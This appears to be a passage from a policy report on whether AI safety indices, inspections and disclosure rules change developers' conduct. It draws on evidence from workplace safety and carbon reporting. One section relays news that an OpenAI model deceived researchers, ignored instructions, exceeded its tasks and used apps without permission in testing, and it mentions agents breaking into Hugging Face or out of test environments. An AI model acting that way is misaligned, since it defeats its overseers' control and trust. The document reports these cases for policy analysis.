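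HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work* reports on a survey of 2,400 executives and employees. Ninety per cent of the executives believed that employees were comfortable raising concerns about AI, but three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour because they feared retaliation. The executives could be right that most employees are comfortable, but a company can miss a serious fault if even one employee is too afraid to report it. A survey of executives alone would not have shown how many employees felt unsafe.

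Four of the seven people who wrote the 1,000-company survey paper worked at Accenture, a consultancy that sells advice on AI. A consultancy can benefit from high figures, which make customers fear falling behind, and from low ones, which suggest that customers need help. An outside firm recruited the respondents for this survey, whereas a consultancy may recruit through its business contacts, who tend to be large companies already spending money on the subject. The paper also publishes its scoring rules, so readers can find the problems with them. An index that uses survey answers should at least ask a random sample of respondents for a document or demonstration, then publish how often the evidence supported their answers.

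### Which barriers recur

The table sorts the findings using the COM-B model. Some barriers could go in more than one group. For example, fear of retaliation is a feeling, but it may come from a real lack of protection.

| Component | Barrier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Staff lack training or misread test results | Deng and colleagues; about a fifth of companies in Reuel and colleagues lacked enough people with key skills |
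| Capability | Testers define risk too narrowly | Alvarado Garcia and Oguine |
| Opportunity | Too little time, money or staff before a launch | Rakova and colleagues; Ali and colleagues; Deng and colleagues |
| Opportunity | Nobody has clear responsibility, or those who do lack authority | Rakova and colleagues; Ali and colleagues |
| Motivation | Employers reward revenue, user numbers or speed | Rakova and colleagues; Ali and colleagues; Deng and colleagues |
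| Motivation | Staff fear the consequences of speaking up | Ali and colleagues; HRreview; AIWI's interviews |

Pressure to launch is the most consistently reported barrier. It appears in both early studies and in most of the 161 that Deng and colleagues reviewed, and AI researchers expect it at the leading developers. It also affects the other barriers, since staff without time can't take training, and a person with no authority over the schedule can't give them that time. Training alone would therefore probably achieve little at many of these companies.

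People's accounts of what stopped them don't show what would have happened without that obstacle, so more time might not solve the problem. Only two of the 161 studies included a controlled experiment.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and said the model had fallen short on safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. According to the newspaper, the model did not follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

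The early interviewees would have been surprised to see a company give up a launch because of a safety test. In COM-B terms, OpenAI's staff had the capability to find the problem, and somebody had the authority to act on it. The decision is also evidence against the simplest competition explanation, that a developer with close rivals releases whatever it has.

But private incentives could have led to the same decision. A model that ignores instructions and uses apps without permission is a poor product as well as a dangerous one. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so another incident would have been especially damaging. Legal pressure may also have contributed, since California's attorney general announced an investigation of the company that same month. OpenAI also lost fairly little by holding the model back. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September, and it released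 a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026).

All of these explanations predict the same choice, and outsiders can't tell what OpenAI would have done without the break-in or the investigation. They also don't know whether OpenAI sold earlier models despite similar test results. If internal records showed that OpenAI had set its standard before the tests and applied it to earlier models too, a working safety process would be the more likely explanation. A standard that appeared only after July would point to outside pressure. Until an outsider has checked, an index should record the decision as a reported action.

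### The employees' letter

Two months earlier, staff at several leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules that could control the speed of automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatures on 28 July, including those of staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later listed 1,171. The signatories want the means to slow down, but the letter does not call for an immediate pause.

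The letter's reasoning is close to the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues. Its signatories write that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, so individual restraint isn't enough. By contrast, none of the 100 largest listed companies had acknowledged competitive dynamics as a risk in their official documents. The letter would not change that result, because employees signed it as individuals. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan, so the letter had support from some leaders as well as staff.

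Other explanations fit the letter too. Asking a government to act can be diffusion of responsibility if it lets a company put off steps it could take now. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, seems to have had this in mind when he added that he would like developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily. Some people may have signed because colleagues they respect did, which would be professional influence or imitation. A leading company might also welcome limits that preserve its lead.

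The number of signatures doesn't show which of these motives people had, because everybody signed the same text. It also doesn't show how many colleagues saw the letter and declined to sign. A better test would be possible if governments built the tools and a credible agreement bound all the main developers. If competition prevents companies from slowing down, they should then accept delays they refuse today. If they still lobbied for exemptions, the cost of safety to each company would be the better explanation.

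## What experiments show about inspection, disclosure and ratings

To learn whether measuring and publishing conduct changes it, researchers have to compare organisations that were inspected, rated or forced to report with similar ones that were not. Interviews and surveys can't show what a company would have done without that scrutiny. Most such comparisons come from other industries, such as manufacturing and mining.

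The nearest equivalent among AI developers is the rise in scores on the Foundation Model Transparency Index after companies had a chance to respond to their draft scores. The rise came too quickly for much else to explain it, but the scores measure only what the companies published. The trend in AI Safety Index grades is even less informative, because there is no similar group of ungraded developers to compare it with.

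### Random inspections in California

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace because of an accident or a complaint. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, which could make inspections look harmful. Comparing the same workplace before and after an inspection could make inspections look more effective than they are, because an unusually bad year is often followed by a more normal one. According to *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014), even studies that adjust statistically for differences between inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate.

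California's safety regulator chose some workplaces at random for inspection, which largely avoids both problems. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that the regulator had not inspected. All were in high-injury industries, and the data covered 1996 to 2006. Each comparison workplace was in the same industry and region as its inspected counterpart, had at least ten employees and had gone at least two years without an inspection.

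After an inspection, injuries fell by just over 9 per cent relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 per cent. Inspections had no detectable effect on sales, employment, credit ratings or the chance of going out of business.

The injury counts came from workers' compensation claims, so an inspection might have discouraged claims instead of preventing injuries. The cost figures make this less likely, because workers would probably give up claims for minor injuries first, which would raise the average cost of the remaining claims. The average cost instead fell by roughly 18 per cent.

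Levine (2012) told Congress that the team had analysed the inspections as scientists analyse a clinical trial. The US Department of Labor's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, a review that shares the paper's title, was more cautious and rated the causal evidence "moderate". The regulator had picked workplaces at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it picked from, so they had to find comparison workplaces themselves. The inspected and comparison workplaces had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large error unlikely.

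This is good evidence for inspections but provides little evidence about the effect of publishing the results. Californian inspectors can enter a workplace, order repairs and impose fines, while someone compiling an index from public documents can do none of these.

### The British carbon mandate

In 2013 the UK began to require listed companies to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, without requiring them to emit less. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared 24 of these companies with about 100 listed companies in other European countries from 2009 to 2018. It used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group under the mandate. If the British companies' emissions had fallen by 10 per cent and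 the others' by 2 per cent, the method would attribute a fall of about 8 per cent to the mandate.

The estimated cut in emissions was about 8 per cent. Emissions relative to production costs fell by about 13 per cent, so lower output alone does not explain the cut. Profit margins did not change significantly. Companies with many sites, several lines of business or a large share of their emissions abroad made smaller cuts.

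The mandate revealed almost nothing new about these emissions. Large industrial sites already reported checked figures to a public European register, and more than two-thirds of the British companies also took part in a voluntary disclosure scheme. The mandate just saved readers from having to work out which sites belonged to which company. Downar and colleagues think it worked as a "pillory", by exposing companies to pressure from customers, employees and investors. They also cite a study of American mines, which became safer after a law made mining companies repeat their already public accident records in their annual reports. Both results are encouraging for an AI risk index, which also gathers scattered public information in one place.

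But the effect on emissions lasted only about two years. The gap between British companies and the others opened at once, then closed. British companies may have relaxed, or the others may have caught up. New EU reporting rules could have helped the others catch up, but only from 2017, after the gap had begun to close. Saeri and colleagues cite the 8 per cent cut to show what disclosure of AI risks might achieve, but their argument is weaker because the effect was so short.

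The size of the cut also depends on the researchers' choices. Downar and colleagues left out sites that had shut down. Their estimates rose to between 17 and 19 per cent when they attributed temporary shutdowns to the mandate, and fell to as low as 5 per cent when they used a shorter period before the mandate. An earlier draft, Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2020), put the cut at 14 to 18 per cent and found a 9 per cent rise in production costs that was no longer significant in the published version. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, estimated a cut of about 16 per cent from the same law, but relied on figures that companies had volunteered and on outside estimates instead of the checked register. All the estimates show a cut, so the mandate probably reduced emissions for a while, by an uncertain amount.

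### Good and bad ratings

A rating adds a judgement to the published facts. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected companies with poor environmental ratings to respond most, especially if they could improve cheaply or had much to gain. KLD, an agency that advised investors on companies' social and environmental conduct, had decided to rate more companies, and they used this expansion to test their prediction. Companies with poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than the others did.

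Good ratings may lead companies to perform worse. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes a study of KLD's first ratings, from the early 1990s, in which companies with favourable ratings performed worse afterwards. If ratings improve the worst companies but let the best ones slip, companies will become more alike, and average performance may hardly change. In AI, the developers with the best grades also build some of the most capable models, so a decline among them could do more harm than an improvement among the worst-rated developers would prevent.

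Ratings can also affect companies through their peers. The Society Pages' *rating your corporate peers* (2015) summarises research by Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley, who combined KLD's ratings with US government data on toxic emissions for thousands of companies. Companies with more rated peers were more likely to reduce their own emissions. This fits the theory that companies imitate one another, but industries where KLD rated many companies may also have faced more pressure from regulators and campaigners.

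### Disclosing the harmless parts

Companies that have to disclose something can choose what to emphasise. Marquis and Toffel, in *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, measured this for 4,750 companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007. They used estimates by Trucost, a research firm, of which pollutants each company produced and how much damage each pollutant did. For each company, they took the share of its pollutants that it disclosed and subtracted the share of its total damage that came from the disclosed pollutants.

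In their example, a railway company discloses figures for 22 of its 27 pollutants, or 81 per cent, but those 22 cause only 51 per cent of the damage. Its score for selective disclosure is therefore 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30. The score approaches 1 when a company discloses nearly all its pollutants but leaves out the few that cause nearly all the damage. A company that discloses nothing scores 0, the same as one that discloses everything, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of how much each company discloses.

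The most environmentally damaging companies disclosed less selectively than others, especially in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties. Marquis and Toffel conclude that scrutiny deters selective disclosure because heavy polluters expect somebody to check. The study can't prove this, since companies and countries differ in many other ways. For companies in general, neither the number of environmental groups nor the strength of civil liberties made a clear difference.

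Marquis and Toffel overstate one of their results. They write that companies listed only in their home country engaged in selective disclosure nearly twice as much as companies with a foreign listing. The average scores were −0.05 for the first group and −0.11 for the second, and a negative score means that a company disclosed a larger share of its damage than of its pollutants. On average, then, neither group was hiding its most damaging pollutants. One likely reason is that many companies disclosed their greenhouse gases, which do most of the damage in industries such as steel and cement.

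A similar calculation for AI would hardly work, because the best available weights are too close together. Suppose a company acknowledges 18 of the 23 risks that the Delphi panel rated for severity, but leaves out the five most severe. It has covered 78 per cent of the risks. If those 18 had an average severity of 3.0, it would also have covered 76 per cent of the total severity. Its score for selective disclosure would be about 0.03, a tenth of the railway's, even though it had omitted all the risks that experts considered worst. Listing the missing risks would be more informative.

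### When a measure becomes a target

A measure can be accurate until people have a reason to raise their scores on it. Suppose an index awards points for safety documents. At first, developers that test their models carefully have more to write about, so longer documents are a fair sign of careful testing. Then customers start to choose developers by their scores. A developer has ten safety staff, all running tests, and earns one point for each person who runs tests and three for each who writes documents. If it moves five people from tests to documents, its score rises from 10 to 20 while its testing falls by half. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

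Sociologists who studied American law schools found that nearly all the schools tried to reverse-engineer their rankings. Staff broke the ranking into its parts and worked on the ones they could most easily control, for instance by setting targets for applicants' test scores and grades. Some schools moved applicants with low scores into part-time courses, which the main ranking did not count at the time, so their average scores in the ranking rose although they taught the same students.

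The British companies had a similar opportunity, because Downar and colleagues counted only emissions from a company's own sites. A manufacturer could have lowered its measured emissions by closing its own generator and buying electricity, even if the supplier burned just as much coal. An AI developer could likewise lower its count of incidents during tests by moving its riskiest tests to a contractor.

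Audits can catch some of this, provided that the penalty is high enough. An omission is worthwhile for a company when

$$G > q \times d \times P$$

where $G$ is what the company gains by leaving something out, $q$ is the chance of an audit, $d$ is the chance that the auditor finds the omission and $P$ is the penalty. If a developer gains $1 million by leaving out a bad test result, one company in ten faces an audit and auditors find half of all omissions, the penalty has to exceed $20 million. Auditors who see only the documents a company gives them will have a low $d$, so access to raw test records may do more than a bigger fine.

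Index builders can also change the indicators. The publisher of the law school rankings eventually started counting part-time students, which made that trick useless. But frequent changes make it hard to track progress, which is already a problem with the Transparency Index. One solution is to keep a fixed set of core questions and draw the more detailed checks at random each year from a longer published list, so that companies wouldn't know in advance which items they could safely neglect.

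Penalties for omission depend on what readers assume about missing answers. If readers assume the worst, a company that is slightly better than the worst gains by answering. The worst remaining company then has the same reason to answer, and so on until nearly all do. Downar and colleagues suggest that the British mandate forced this kind of unravelling among companies that had disclosed only part of their emissions.

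Readers can penalise an omission only if they know that something is missing. Trucost could estimate the railway's undisclosed pollutants from industry data, and an index with a fixed list of risks makes a missing policy just as easy to see. But nobody outside a developer knows how many incidents it should have reported, so nobody can penalise it for hiding incidents until an auditor finds one.

### Whether these results carry over to AI

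The Californian study had more than 800 workplaces, whereas the latest AI Safety Index covers nine developers. If three of the nine improved after being inspected, researchers could not easily tell whether the inspections or new managers were responsible. The developers also watch one another closely, so inspecting one could change what the others do and spoil the comparison with them.

Effects on rare harms are much harder to detect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of just over 9 per cent in incidents, researchers would need to observe more than 3,000 of them across two groups of equal size. That is feasible for workplace injuries but not for AI disasters. Researchers would have to study near misses instead, such as agents that break out of a test environment, and an outsider would have to count them the same way at every developer.

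AI safety also has no unit like the tonne of carbon. Downar and colleagues point out that greenhouse gases are unusually easy to compare because scientists can measure them physically and convert them to a common scale. European rules also kept the measurement method the same before and after the mandate. Two AI developers that both report a test for dangerous capabilities may have used different questions, amounts of computing power and definitions of failure.

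AI systems also change quickly. The effect of the British carbon mandate lasted about two years, and an AI developer may release several generations of models in that time. A safeguard that an auditor verified on one model may not work on the next. If the response to an AI mandate faded as quickly, the rules would need revision just as companies stopped responding to them.

An academic survey that Downar and colleagues use lists more general conditions for a reporting rule to change conduct. The rule needs precise standards and some enforcement, the information must matter to the value of the business, and managers must be able and motivated to improve. The table compares the conditions each finding depended on with the situation of AI developers.

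| Finding | What it depended on | Situation of AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Random inspections reduced injuries | Inspectors who could enter, order changes and fine | Few regulators have comparable powers |
| A mandate reduced emissions for about two years | A common unit and checked figures | No common unit, and mostly unchecked statements |
| Companies improved after poor ratings | Cheap ways to improve | Cheap for written policies, expensive for delaying a model |
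| Companies with more rated peers cut emissions | Many similar companies | Few peers, and all the best known already have grades |
| Heavily polluting companies disclosed less selectively | Outsiders who could estimate undisclosed damage | Outsiders can rarely estimate undisclosed incidents |

Companies that use AI meet more of these conditions than the developers do. There are thousands of banks, for example, and they suffer fraud every day and measure their losses in money. A rule that made banks publish their losses from AI-assisted fraud would resemble the carbon mandate fairly closely, although banks would first have to agree on how to tell whether a criminal had used AI. The evidence from other industries is therefore a better guide to how an index might affect fraud at banks than to how it might affect misalignment at OpenAI.

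### Which uses of an index have support

The evidence best supports using the index to inform regulators, because inspections have the clearest effect of anything studied here. However, none of these studies tested whether a public index helps a regulator decide where to inspect. If regulators visited only companies with low scores, a company could avoid inspection by writing better documents, so regulators should keep choosing some companies at random.

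There is also a case for informing investors, though it is weaker. Another draft of *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* reports that share prices rose, relative to what overall market movements would predict, for companies that disclosed low emissions for their industry, and fell for those that disclosed high ones. It attributes the cuts in emissions to combined pressure from investors, competitors and other groups. Investors in AI have less information. Saeri and colleagues quote an advisory committee to the US securities regulator, which called companies' disclosures on AI risks "uneven and inconsistent". Their proposal for three tiers of disclosure would help. But investors mostly care about risks that could cost the company money, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They have little reason to object to power centralisation, which could make their shares more valuable.

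Evidence is mixed on whether shaming poor performers works. Shaming probably works best for specific omissions that are inexpensive to fix, such as a developer's failure to publish a whistleblowing policy, since companies respond more when improvement costs little. There is much less reason to expect a poor grade to make a developer delay a profitable model. To discourage complacency among the leading companies, an index should list what they still lack as prominently as what the worst companies lack.

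The evidence that an index spreads good practice is suggestive at best. Companies seem to respond when somebody rates their peers, but Sharkey and Bromley measured actual emissions, whereas the easiest things for AI companies to copy from one another are documents. An index would have a better chance of spreading safety measures that work if it pointed companies to the few that an outsider had tested and gave enough detail for another company to repeat them.
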